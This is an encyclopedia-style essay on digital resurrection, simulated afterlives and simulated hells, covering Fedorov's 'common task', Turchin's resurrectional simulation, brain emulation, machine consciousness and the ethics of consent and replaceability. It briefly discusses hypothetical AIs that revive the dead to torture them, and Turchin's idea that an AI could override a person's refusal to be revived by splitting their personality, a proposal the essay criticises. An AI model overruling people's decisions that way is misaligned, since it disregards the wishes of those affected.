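# Digital resurrection of the dead, digital afterlives and simulated hells

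## What digital resurrection, digital afterlives and simulated hells are

Digital resurrection is the proposed return of a dead person as a mind running on a computer. If the revived person goes on living in a simulated world, that life is a digital afterlife. A simulated hell is a simulated world built to make the minds in it suffer. The wider term, technological resurrection, also covers revival in a living body. The hope behind it is older than computers. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, wanted science to gather the atoms of the dead and put them back together.

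Suppose a schoolteacher named Marta dies in 2026. She leaves letters, some hours of voice recordings, twenty years of messages on other people's phones, and DNA in a hairbrush. She may also have paid a company to preserve her brain. Centuries later, a society with vastly more computing power uses this material to build a program that has most of her memories, talks as she did and believes that it is Marta. Her revivers could put her in a simulated town with her parents and her husband, and let her live there without limit. With much the same engineering, they could instead run her in a world of pain for as long as the machines last, perhaps because they decide that she did wrong in life or because their religion requires a hell for people like her.

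### What the revivers start from

In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov list the known proposals from the technically simplest to the most hypothetical, and acknowledge that none of them is possible yet. Most of the differences between the proposals depend on what is left of the person.

Turchin and Chernyakov think resurrection has the best chance of working if the brain has been preserved, either in cold storage (cryonics) or with chemicals, because this route requires the fewest assumptions about minds and future technology. Future engineers might repair the brain and wake the person, or they might slice it, scan the slices and run the result as software.

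If the revivers don't have Marta's brain, they can only rebuild her from her records, her DNA and what others remember of her, which is called indirect mind uploading. They might take a general model of a human mind and adjust it until it behaves as the records show she behaved. They might train a system on her messages in date order to predict the next one. Or they might simulate her whole life, starting from her DNA and the conditions of her childhood and correcting the simulation wherever it departs from what they know of her.

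Simulating one life means simulating everyone who mattered in it. Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* concludes that re-running all of human history at once, which he calls a resurrectional simulation, would take fewer resources per person. A single fact would then help reconstruct many minds. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it. In his scheme, an advanced AI gathers every surviving record, starts the simulation from known early conditions, and steers it towards known outcomes, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*. It skips the worst pain. When a simulated person dies, the AI stores the state of their mind, and after the simulation ends it moves the stored minds into an afterlife. The afterlife at first resembles what each person's religion led them to expect, and the AI gradually teaches them where they really are.

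One route needs no information about Marta. In 2006 the writer Paul Almond imagined a technician who has lost a dead person's brain scan and fills an empty file with ones and zeros from a quantum random generator. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so in some branch the file matches the lost scan exactly. But in nearly every branch the file is garbage, so the technician should not expect to get the right one. A random string of *n* bits matches a given file with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, and for a mind of 10¹⁵ bytes, the size Turchin supposes, *n* is eight quadrillion.

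These routes can be combined. Turchin proposes using records to determine as much of the mind as they can and randomness to fill in the rest. It is therefore useful to ask of any scheme how much of the rebuilt mind comes from the dead person and how much from guesswork. Fidelity is how closely the result matches the original. More speculative ideas, including time travel and archives kept by aliens, depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

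Fidelity will also depend on who revives the dead and why. Turchin and Chernyakov consider a benevolent superintelligence that revives everyone for their own sake, an AI that does so only to model the past accurately, grieving relatives, and the dead themselves, who can leave instructions. Marta's daughter might settle for a version that sounds like her mother at dinner, while Marta would presumably want a more faithful one.

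### Copying behaviour and copying a mind

The difference between the daughter's standard and Marta's is roughly the difference between a simulation and an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the report that set out a research programme for copying brains into software, define the two formally. A system has a state *x* that changes according to some rule *f* under inputs *I*, and produces outputs *O*:

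*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same point and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it reproduces the internal process that leads to the outputs.

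Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. Ask it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, though, and it will most likely make something up, where an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have written the same one. (Confusingly, "simulation" is also the ordinary word for a simulated world, as in "resurrectional simulation". An emulated person could live in a simulated town.)

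The formal definition is too strict for brains. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, so no copy would track the original moment by moment. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, which would make the copy indistinguishable from one way the original might have continued. They use "mind emulation" for a brain emulator good enough to produce the experience of a mind, and "person emulation" for one that reproduces a particular mind, which digital resurrection in the full sense requires.

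It also needs the information to exist. In 1992 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed that a person is truly dead only when the structures that encoded their memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. This is called information-theoretic death. Merkle's *Information-Theoretic Death* gives the example of a person who has a heart attack and is then cremated. He points out that a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window stops working, but its files are still on the disk. By this standard, Marta may be legally dead for centuries without being truly dead. The criterion applies only to her remains, however, and Turchin's simulation is an attempt to get around it by inferring what her brain held from evidence outside the brain.

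Three more terms come from the literature on very large numbers of minds. An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one mind's experience, such as the second in which the revived Marta first hears her husband's voice. Measure is the share that a kind of observer or outcome has among all that exist. If a quantum coin decides whether a half-remembered John S. comes back as John Smith or John Simpson, the real Smith returns in half the branches, so his return has a measure of one half. An s-risk is a risk of suffering far beyond anything in history, such as the risk that an AI revives everyone who ever lived in order to torture them.

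### Whether a program can be conscious

All of this assumes that a program could have conscious experiences. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calls this assumption substrate-independence, meaning that a system that carries out the right computations can be conscious whether it consists of neurons or silicon. The assumption rests on computational functionalism. Functionalism holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, other states and behaviour. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that the computational version is narrower and that people often conflate the two. Computational functionalism adds that the roles are computational, and it depends on several separately disputable claims, beginning with the claim that a computer can compute what a brain does.

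Most of the specialists polled think a computer could in principle have subjective experience. When Caviola and Saad (2025) put the question to 67 experts in *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median answer was a 90% probability. The median was 88% for brain simulations and 70% for machine-learning systems. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already took digital minds seriously. Philosophers are less convinced. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, cite a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. That question was about AI in general, and the case for consciousness is stronger for an emulated human brain.

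In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel lists people who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. They include the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth applies this doubt to uploading. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, a position called biological naturalism, but says that this is a minority view and that he cannot prove it.

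Much of the dispute is about a thought experiment in which Marta's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, and it seems odd to say that her experience fades out while she goes on insisting that it hasn't. Proponents conclude that experience depends on function, not tissue. Seth replies that the replacement is impossible, because some neurons appear to fire to clear their own metabolic waste, and a chip that copied them perfectly would need a metabolism too. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could make a perfect silicon neuron, but a weaker reason to think that the part left out matters for experience. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) argue in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that a defender of biology has to show both that some feature is unique to living tissue and that consciousness depends on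 it. They think nobody has yet shown both for the same feature.

Seth also argues by analogy with a simulated rainstorm, which makes nothing wet. But he allows an exception for things that are themselves computations, and a computational functionalist thinks consciousness is one of them, so the analogy mostly restates the disagreement. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) tries to resolve it by tying consciousness to a causal structure in the system's own workings, rather than to an observer's description of them. The question for Marta would then be whether the machine running her has that structure.

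Asking her whether she is conscious would not settle the question. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that every experimental test of consciousness relies on what subjects report or do, and a faithful copy would report just what Marta would have reported. If biology matters to consciousness in a way that doesn't affect how the brain processes information, no experiment could reveal it. They concede that biology might still matter in this way.

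The moral questions depend on whether programs can feel anything. If they can't, then a digital paradise benefits none of its inhabitants, a simulated hell torments nobody, and Marta stays dead however well her copy talks. Only the biological versions of the idea would remain, such as Turchin and Chernyakov's suggestion of writing a recovered mind back into a newly grown body. If we are uncertain, a one-in-ten chance that the program can suffer is a strong reason not to put it in a hell, but the same chance that it can feel anything is a weak reason to pay for reviving it.

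### How things stand in late 2026

Nobody has revived a dead person by any of these methods. Companies do sell deadbots, which are chatbots or avatars that imitate a dead person using that person's data. Turchin and Chernyakov count this as partial resurrection at most, because it reconstructs the person's behaviour but not their inner states. Cryonics organisations continue to preserve people in the hope that someone will later be able to revive them.

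Emulation is a long way behind both. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* for years, yet attempts to emulate its brain activity have failed, as the doctoral student Davy Deng notes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Deng concludes that the wiring alone does not contain enough information. Mapping the brain of a fly took hundreds of scientists six years, and researchers expect the mouse to take another ten to fifteen. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The main obstacle is a lack of data rather than computing power, since large clusters have already run simplified networks approaching the scale of a human brain. As of 2025, no method had recorded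 the individual spikes of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

### Three positions

People who take the prospect seriously disagree about what should be done with it. Some think the living, or their successors, ought to raise the dead. Fedorov thought we owe this to our parents, and Turchin extends the duty to earlier generations, since Marta would be lonely without her parents, who would miss theirs, and so on back. Others would leave the dead alone, because many never agreed to return and the same resources could give good lives to new people who need no rehabilitation. A third group thinks simulated punishment could be just. They appeal to retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not anyone benefits, and argue that many of the worst wrongdoers died before any court could try them.

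Supporters of resurrection and supporters of punishment both depend on enough of the original person surviving in brains or records, and on the person who wakes being the one who died. If she is only a stranger with Marta's memories, reviving her does not rescue Marta, and punishing her for what Marta did punishes an innocent person. Both groups disagree with opponents, and with each other, about whether re-running history would make its victims suffer again, who would have power over the revived dead, and how likely it is that someone with that power would build a hell. Even in a kind afterlife, endless life might not be good for the person living it. Some physicists and philosophers also doubt the premise everyone else shares, that Marta's death in 2026 was the end of her. If the universe is large enough to contain exact duplicates of her, she may have carried on somewhere.

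## The case that the living should raise the dead

Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian at the Rumyantsev Museum in Moscow, made the first sustained case for raising the dead by technical means. He lived on tea and hard rolls, owned no furniture and wore a coat so ragged that strangers took him for a beggar. After he died, two followers, Vladimir Kozhevnikov and Nikolai Peterson, compiled *The Philosophy of the Common Task* from his papers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, the first two volumes appeared in 1906 and 1913, and the third remained unpublished.

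Nikolai Fedorov's "common task" is to abolish death and bring back everyone who has ever died. In March 1878 Dostoevsky wrote to Fedorov's student Peterson to ask whether Fedorov meant this as an allegory or expected the dead to return in actual bodies. Fedorov meant actual bodies, as Young (2013) explains in *Russian thought lecture 9: Nikolai Fedorov and the utopia of the resurrected*, and he expected human beings to raise the dead themselves.

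### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov starts from the fact that children receive their lives from their parents and then take their parents' place. He thought this put the living in debt to the dead, and that modern people made matters worse by taking pride in it. He called progress "generational egoism", because each generation that believes in it thinks itself superior to the people it has replaced. In *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) connect his anger at progress to the famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, which colonial rule and capitalism made far deadlier. "Progress is true hell," Fedorov wrote, and he thought the proper human task was to lead its victims out. He complained that socialists worried about the inequality between rich and poor but ignored the deeper one between the living and the dead.

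He based his method on the physics he knew. A body is made of particles, and death scatters them. He concluded that people must learn to direct "all the molecules and atoms of the external world" (quoted in Prisco, 2015, *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology*) and rebuild the fathers as they were before they died. Some particles may have drifted off the Earth, so research teams would have to search the Moon, the planets and beyond. The resurrected would also need somewhere to live, so they would settle other worlds, perhaps in bodies altered to survive there.

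Turchin has said that Fedorov was wrong about the atoms, because the information in the brain matters, not the particular atoms that carried it. This criticism is mostly fair, but Fedorov also suggested rebuilding bodies from the "outlines left by the waves caused by the vibration of molecules", which is already an idea about traces. He also told materialists who found resurrection absurd that if a person is a machine, as they held, they should expect consciousness to return once somebody reassembled the machine.

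The task would involve every science. Fedorov saw the early experiments in making rain as a first step towards controlling nature, and he expected solar power and research into memory to follow. He also hoped that a project this large would redirect the energy people spent on war. He predicted that if they did not take it up, technology would serve only the comfort and lust of the living.

Fedorov thought the living could not become immortal on their own. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's page *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection* includes the passage "For the living immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead." He saw death as disintegration and unity as its opposite, and he thought humanity would still be divided if it left its earlier generations dead. His immortal society would contain everyone who had ever lived, but he expected births to stop. He thought that people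 who respond to death by having children only produce more people who will die, and that the energy they put into sex should go into resurrection.

### Raising the dead instead of waiting

Fedorov drew on the difference between two similar Russian words. *Voskresenie* is the resurrection that Christians await from God, and *voskreshenie* is the act of raising somebody. Dobieszewski (2012), in *Nikolai Fyodorov*, describes *voskreshenie* as something God accomplishes through human beings. Christ's own resurrection remains a mystery that nobody can imitate, but the raising of Lazarus is a model for human work. Fedorov said that Christ had shown people what to do and left them to find out how to do it.

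This made waiting for the Last Day a kind of negligence. It also led to disputes with other Christians. Medzibrodszky reconstructs early ones in which Peterson argued with Prince Evgenii Trubetskoy and S. A. Golovanenko over whether Fedorov's teaching was "purely immanent", meaning that it left nothing for God to do. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein reports that the Orthodox Church regards Fedorov's views as heretical for much the same reason.

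The philosopher Vladimir Solovyov at first had no such doubts, and in 1881 he told Fedorov that he accepted the project "unconditionally and without any discussion". In a later letter he raised what is probably still the best objection from inside the tradition. He wrote that physical resurrection could not be the goal in itself, because bringing people back while they were still trying to devour each other would restore humanity at the stage of cannibalism, which nobody should want. Solovyov expected immortality to come at the end of a gradual improvement of the human spirit.

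Fedorov also had a low opinion of people as they were. He accused his contemporaries of a covert cannibalism because they lived off the dead and made excuses for it. But he thought Solovyov had postponed people's improvement indefinitely by giving them nothing to do. Fedorov believed that people become better by working to raise the dead. They learn to cooperate because the work requires it, and they stop seeing their parents' deaths as a natural condition of their own lives. Stepanova compares this to the idea that physical labour turned apes into humans, with spiritual work now supposed to turn immoral, mortal people into moral, immortal ones.

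This is a reasonable answer for the workers, but the dead have done none of the work, so a murderer raised after two hundred years would have the same character he died with. Fedorov's plan partly solves this problem, because it starts with the closest relatives and moves backwards. Each generation, once raised, could help to raise the one before it and be changed by doing so, except for the earliest humans, who would have nobody left to raise.

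If an AI does all the work, as in Turchin's simulation, the remedy is lost because the work no longer improves the living or the revived. Turchin instead has the AI educate the revived and upgrade their minds. That may deal with the cannibals, but it means that the AI changes people instead of people changing themselves, and Solovyov's question becomes one about what the AI should be allowed to do as an educator.

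### Fedorov's successors

Space travel was the first part of the programme to attract engineers. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the founder of Russian rocket science, spent three years studying in the museum where Fedorov worked, and later described the colonisation of space as a route to human perfection and immortality. In December 1920 the anarchist Alexander Svyatogor and the poet Alexander Yaroslavsky founded the Biocosmists, a group whose slogan was "Immortalism and Interplanetarism". Writers now call these figures Russian cosmists, although Medzibrodszky points out that Fedorov's name became attached to that label only after the Soviet Union fell.

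Some of the modern successors are religious. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members combine Mormon belief with an interest in radical technology, held a conference in 2019 on the theme "Redeeming Our Dead", and Turchin sent it a video lecture. The theme would have been familiar to Mormons, whose church already performs baptisms on behalf of dead ancestors. The writer Giulio Prisco considers the association and Terasem, a newer religious movement, open to Fedorov's vision. In Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* (2025), Prisco gives his own view that God wants people to raise the dead with science. One of his readers supported this view by citing Matthew 10:8, where Jesus tells his disciples to heal the sick and raise the dead themselves.

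Prisco also offers an argument that doesn't rely on scripture. He agrees with David Hume that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", but thinks technology turns what ought to be into what is. This describes the ambition well but doesn't help anyone decide whether universal resurrection ought to happen.

The secular versions change how the dead would be resurrected more than they change the moral argument for doing it. Prisco connects Fedorov's idea of resurrecting people from their dust to the physicist Frank Tipler's emulations at the end of the universe, and then to "quantum archaeology", the hope that future engineers could read the past directly. Turchin relies on computers and surviving records, but he still cites Fedorov's obligation to the fathers as a reason to use them. It is less clear whether that obligation holds without Fedorov's religion.

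### The debt to ancestors

In secular terms, Fedorov's argument goes roughly as follows. Everyone alive received life from their ancestors, and each generation makes room for the next by dying, so the living have gained from their ancestors' loss. People who gain from someone else's loss owe that person restitution. If science ever allows descendants to give their ancestors' lives back, they should.

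The step about expense is doubtful. Marta would have died at about the same time if she had never had a daughter. Fedorov's description fits a whole population better than a family. If nobody died, a finite planet would fill up, so the young as a group do live in space that the dead have left. But restitution normally requires that one person's gain came out of another's loss. Without that connection, the daughter owes Marta gratitude rather than restitution. Gratitude can be a serious obligation, but it isn't obvious that someone who receives a gift she never asked for must return one of the same size.

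Fedorov's argument is stronger when it concerns the victims of progress, because some people have gained from particular deaths. Suppose a merchant family grew rich by shipping grain out of a famine district, and its heirs still have the money. Many people would say that the heirs owe something to the victims' descendants. If revival were possible, the heirs could pay the victims directly. But this duty is narrower than the one Fedorov wanted, and it has little to do with ancestry, since the heirs would owe it to strangers.

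A debt for being born also gives us no reason to raise people who had no children. They include everyone who died in childhood, a large share of all the people who have ever lived and arguably those who lost the most by dying. Fedorov could reply that humanity is one family and that we should bring back our dead brothers and sisters as well as our parents. (He usually wrote of sons and fathers, but Dobieszewski defends him against the charge that he forgot daughters, and points out that he thought love for parents first arose in them.) But nobody owes their life to a sister who died at four. The reason to bring her back must be something else, such as love or the fact that she missed most of the life she could have had.

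Dobieszewski also takes up the philosopher Vladimir Bibikhin's complaint that the fathers, despite their numbers, never made their children safe and left them to die in turn. If every son must give life back to his father, the fathers had the same duty to their own fathers, and none of them fulfilled it. Dobieszewski concludes that ordinary fathers are too imperfect to inspire the project, and that Fedorov needs God, the one father who makes up for the failings of the rest.

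Turchin can't use that answer in a secular argument. He could say that earlier generations did nothing wrong because they had no means of raising anyone, which seems correct. But by the same reasoning, nobody alive today has failed in a duty to raise the dead either. Until the technology exists, the living could owe at most some effort to develop it and to keep the records it would need.

What remains resembles the duty adult children have towards ageing parents, which is strong between people who knew each other and weakens quickly as the relationship becomes more distant. It would give Marta's daughter a good reason to bring Marta back, but very little reason to bring back a Bronze Age farmer, even one who was her ancestor.

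### Death as a harm that can be repaired

Fedorov's second argument does not depend on ancestry. He thought philosophers had wasted their time asking why anything exists, when the question people care about is why the living die. He regarded death as a condition with causes. Everyone who has died so far has stayed dead, but he did not think this proved that death must be permanent. He also thought that refraining from murder was not enough to satisfy the commandment not to kill, because he took its full meaning to be "raise the dead".

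Most people would agree that if Marta's heart stops in a restaurant and a doctor at the next table knows how to restart it, the doctor should do so. A common explanation is that death is bad for Marta because it deprives her of years that would have been worth living. It deprives her of those years whether reviving her becomes possible after five minutes or five centuries. By Merkle's criterion of information-theoretic death, bringing her back after centuries could still count as a rescue. Turchin likewise compares the dead to the terminally ill, whom societies look after even though paying surrogate mothers to have healthy babies would cost far less.

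Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus would reject the argument's first step. They hold that death can't harm the person who dies, because once it has happened there is nobody left to be harmed, so there is no harm to repair. But if they are right, it is hard to explain why the doctor should act for Marta's sake and not just for her daughter's. Anyone who thinks rescue benefits the person rescued has good reason to reject the Epicurean view.

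One of the more important differences between the restaurant and a revival centuries later is urgency. The doctor has only a few minutes to act, but Marta would notice no difference between waking in 2400 and waking in 3400. A society could therefore accept that it ought to revive her, attend to the needs of the living for another thousand years, and leave her no worse off, provided that what is left of her lasts. Preserving it is urgent, because letters burn and hard drives fail, and losing a record may mean losing part of her. So in the near term the argument is mainly a case for preservation, which is cheap compared with revival. Fedorov, who worked in a museum, counted history and museum studies among the sciences of the common task. Turchin urges people to help preserve data about all of humanity, not only about themselves.

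The repair would also be incomplete. Revivers might give a girl who starved at four in 1877 a long and happy life, but not the life she would have had in her village, growing up with her brothers and marrying someone she met there. Reviving the whole village would come closer to that life, which is a reason to revive everybody, as Fedorov insisted. By contrast, a man who died at ninety-five, tired and with his affairs in order, may have lost little that needs restoring.

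This argument seems stronger than the argument from debt. It covers childless people, gives most weight to those who died youngest, and doesn't rely on God or family. But it fails if any one of its conditions is not met. If the program that wakes is not Marta, her revivers have made a new person and repaired nothing. If her new life would be miserable, they have added a second harm to the first. And if she would have refused to return, it is hard to call her revival a rescue.

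### Why one revival might require all the others

Turchin addresses his own argument to people who would rather create new, happy people than bring back old ones. It begins with a single revival. The revived person would be lonely and would have the same obligation to revive her own parents, so by induction the argument extends to everyone who has ever lived, "and maybe even animals". In the talk to the Mormon transhumanists, he also mentioned obligations to children and spouses.

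Because the obligation runs from parent to child as well as from child to parent, a chain that starts with Marta reaches everyone. If it ran only from child to parent, the chain would bring back only her direct ancestors. Any two people share an ancestor if one goes back far enough, so a path always leads from Marta up to a shared ancestor and down to the other person. The girl who starved in 1877 comes back, even though she had no descendants, because her mother wants her.

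The obligation also doesn't have to fade over a hundred generations, even though Marta feels nothing for an ancestor that remote, because each step in the chain joins people who had a bond of their own. Her grandmother, once revived, misses her own mother just as much as Marta missed hers.

One estranged son also doesn't prevent his ancestors from being brought back, because his siblings can ask for them. Suppose a woman had four children, and each has a one-in-five chance of not wanting her back. If their feelings are independent, the chance that all four reject her is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or about 1 in 600. But siblings' feelings are often correlated. All four children of a violent father may reject him, and then his return would depend on whether his parents or somebody else asked for it.

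Turchin's remark about animals is a serious point, because every human being had parents, and their line leads back gradually to ancestors who weren't human. The chain presumably stops at creatures that couldn't miss a particular individual, though nobody could say exactly which generation that was. A practical limit would come much earlier, because by Turchin's account uncertainty about the past grows exponentially as one goes back, and revivers can't owe anyone an impossible resurrection. The earliest people they could recover would then have to live without their parents, or with parents whom the revivers had largely invented.

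The step from missing someone to being owed their return is weaker. Marta's wish to see her mother gives the revivers a reason to bring her back, but they must also consider the cost and whether her mother would want to come. Loneliness also has other remedies. People who emigrate alone, or who outlive everyone they grew up with, sometimes make new friends, and nobody thinks it would have been better to let them die.

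The induction can also support reviving nobody. "If we start," Turchin told the conference, "we have to select almost everybody." Someone who agrees with that, but thinks that raising more than a hundred billion people would be impossible or wrong, should conclude that nobody ought to start with Marta. Even if every link holds, the argument shows only that we must choose between reviving nobody and reviving nearly everyone. It gives no reason for the first revival, so Turchin has to find one elsewhere, most plausibly in the harm that death did to Marta.

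## The case against bringing people back

### New people instead of old ones

Even if death harmed Marta, a society might have better uses for the computers that would run her. Turchin raises this objection to his own view. A woman from 2026 would be poorly suited to the world of 2400 and would need expensive rehabilitation, while a mind designed for that world could be happy from the start. *Righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation*, an essay sympathetic to giving the dead a second chance, offers a "completely made-up guess" that revivers would need between a thousand and a million plausible versions of someone before they could count that person as recovered. Most of these versions would be similar to the person but not the same, and each would take a place that a new person could have had.

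Philosophers call this the question of replaceability. If only the total amount of happiness matters, it makes no difference who has it. In *Taking Life* (2011), published by the National Humanities Center, the philosopher Peter Singer compares sentient beings on this view to containers. Breaking one wouldn't matter if its contents could be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the comparison too seriously, because pleasure can't exist apart from someone who feels it.

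Turchin answers with his comparison to the terminally ill, whom societies don't treat this way. Singer (2012), in *Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability*, an extract from his book *Practical Ethics*, says that we already treat some disabled humans just as the replaceability argument suggests, citing parents who end a pregnancy after a prenatal test and try again. But a fetus has never wanted anything, and hardly anyone would treat a sick adult like that.

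A bigger problem with the comparison is that patients are alive. In 2012, Jacob Cannell's essay *Resurrection through simulation* outlined the idea that Turchin later developed. One commenter pointed out that the revivers would be choosing between two new minds, one modelled on somebody who used to exist and one built to a better design. To answer this, a defender of resurrection has to show that having once lived gives Marta a claim that the better-designed mind lacks.

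Singer's explanation of why persons are irreplaceable may supply an argument against bringing people back. McMahan (2025) writes in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that Singer's explanation relies on persons' desire to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart objected that if other people's desires can outweigh that desire, newly created desires should be able to outweigh it too. Singer replied with his "debit view", on which creating a desire creates a debt and satisfying the desire only cancels that debt, so creating and satisfying new desires can't make up for thwarting an old one.

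Suppose Marta died wanting to live. On the debit view, her unsatisfied desire counts as a debit that creating a million contented strangers would not cancel, but reviving her might. This would favour reviving the dead over creating new people. McMahan rejects the debit view because it implies that satisfying our desires never makes us better off than having none. It is also unclear whether a desire still counts when the person who had it no longer exists. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009), Singer once considered a "prior existence" rule for self-conscious beings, which would leave merely possible people out of the calculation. It is not obvious how that rule would apply to someone who used to exist.

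A stronger reply appeals to personal bonds. Cannell expects people to care most about themselves, then their families, then others roughly in order of closeness, and so to prefer recreating their relatives to creating strangers. One commenter would rather live in an afterlife with their grandparents in it than among anybody's "better designs". For Marta's daughter, no new person could take Marta's place. But this makes revival valuable partly as a favour to the living, and it gives little reason to revive people whom nobody misses. Another commenter suggested that whoever creates minds will want "rescue people" to be the right policy, so that they can expect to be rescued themselves. That reason would cover strangers, but it rests more on self-interest than on an obligation to the dead.

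Abundant resources would make the choice between bringing back the dead and creating new people easier, but wouldn't remove it. Turchin estimates that even a physical re-enactment of history would need no more than one solar system. A strict total utilitarian would still ask how many new people could live in that solar system. The objection seems strong against someone who believes that only total happiness matters, but weak against anyone who thinks particular people can have claims on us.

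### The consent of the dead

Marta can't agree to her revival. She might have agreed beforehand, by paying for preservation or leaving instructions, but most of the dead never considered the question. Turchin notes that people have usually expressed their wishes about death through religion. A medieval farmer who prayed for resurrection wanted more life, but he hoped to get it from God, so it is hard to say whether his prayer counts as consent to being revived as a computer program.

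Doctors treat unconscious strangers on the assumption that they would want to live, and revivers could assume the same about people who left no instructions. They could also tell the people they revive what had happened and let them choose to die. Many supporters of revival should accept this, since *Dying to Live* (2023) considers it highly unlikely that transhumanists would oppose assisted dying. But this safeguard depends on the revivers keeping their word, and it doesn't help someone who had refused to be revived at all.

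Whether ignoring such a refusal wrongs the dead is part of a larger dispute about posthumous interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out the main positions. Thomas Nagel thought that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man. George Pitcher explained how this could happen without causes working backwards in time. If Marta wants her reputation to stay intact, slander after her death makes it true that her desire will be thwarted, and she is worse off while she is alive and has that desire. Ernest Partridge objected that thwarting a desire can harm someone only if the person still has it. Derek Parfit replied that only some desires are conditional on our continuing to have them.

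Revival changes this dispute because it brings back the person who refused. If Marta wakes with her memories and still wants to be dead, her revivers have thwarted a desire she has now, which meets even Partridge's condition. Pitcher's view gives weight to refusals, but also to the wishes of people who died wanting more life.

Turchin would not resurrect people known to have refused. When such a person appears in somebody else's simulated life, the AI would use a non-player character, a figure with no mind behind it, as in a video game. This could work for a neighbour who waves from across the street, but it is harder for a husband. If Marta's husband had refused, his stand-in would have to argue and joke with her for forty years in the same ways that shaped her, and a program that could do that might have to be something close to his mind.

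He also suggests that an AI generating minds at random should never run a model whose setting for wanting resurrection is "false". This filter would keep the AI from creating unwilling strangers. But if the AI also used it to fill gaps in a real man's records, and those records didn't show that he would have refused, it would discard every version of him that didn't want to be resurrected. The versions it ran would all be glad to be there, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the man himself would have agreed.

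Turchin thinks the AI could usually solve the problem that led people to kill themselves or grow tired of life, such as rejection, humiliation or pain. This is often plausible, because someone who dies during a crisis has not necessarily made a settled choice never to live again. In extreme cases, he proposes that the AI split the person in two, keeping the parts of the personality that want to live and switching off the part that wants to disappear.

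It isn't clear that an AI could tell these parts apart. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive, from conditional ones, which matter only if we are going to be alive anyway. A woman who wants to die may still want dinner if she has to live until the evening. An AI that found her liking for food, music and company could mistake it for a part of her that wants to live. Even if the AI sorted the desires correctly, splitting her would overrule her decision and leave behind someone who had never needed to make it. People often refuse things with mixed feelings, but the refusal is still their decision. Hospitals don't operate on a patient who has refused surgery just because part of her was tempted to accept.

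Turchin's last argument is that refusal backfires. A friendly AI would respect it and a hostile one wouldn't, so on this argument a person who refuses out of fear of hostile AI makes it more likely that one will revive her. Let *f* be the chance that friendly revivers bring Marta back and *h* the chance that hostile ones do, and suppose for simplicity that at most one of these happens. If somebody revives her, the chance that they are hostile is *h*/(*f* + *h*). When friendly revivers respect her refusal, *f* falls to zero and the fraction rises to one, but the chance that hostile revivers bring her back is still *h*.

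In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, friendly revivers bring Marta back in 90, hostile revivers bring her back in 10, and nobody does in the other 900.

| | Marta does not refuse | Marta refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly revival | 90 | 0 |
| Hostile revival | 10 | 10 |
| No revival | 900 | 990 |
| Hostile share of revivals | 10% | 100% |
| Overall chance of hostile revival | 1% | 1% |

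So the claim is true of the ratio of bad futures to good ones, but not of the risk of a bad one. By refusing, Marta loses 90 good futures, which is a reason not to refuse if she would have enjoyed them, but she adds no bad ones. If she also burns her letters and has her brain cremated, she probably lowers *h* too, since a hostile reviver needs information as much as a friendly one does.

The claim would hold if Marta could ignore every future in which nobody revives her, on the grounds that she will never experience it. Then only the ratio would matter. This is the reasoning behind quantum immortality, and it needs a separate defence. The claim might also hold if friendly AIs could rescue tortured minds by running many copies of them, as Turchin suggests elsewhere, but chose not to rescue refusers. Turchin himself calls the rescue idea controversial.

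Turchin concludes that revivers should interpret a refusal in light of these probabilities rather than literally. Some refusals can be reinterpreted for a simpler reason. If Marta refused only because she feared torture, a benevolent reviver knows that her reason doesn't apply. But she may have refused because she thought one life was enough, and facts about hostile AI are irrelevant to that reason.

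### Whether the dead need anything

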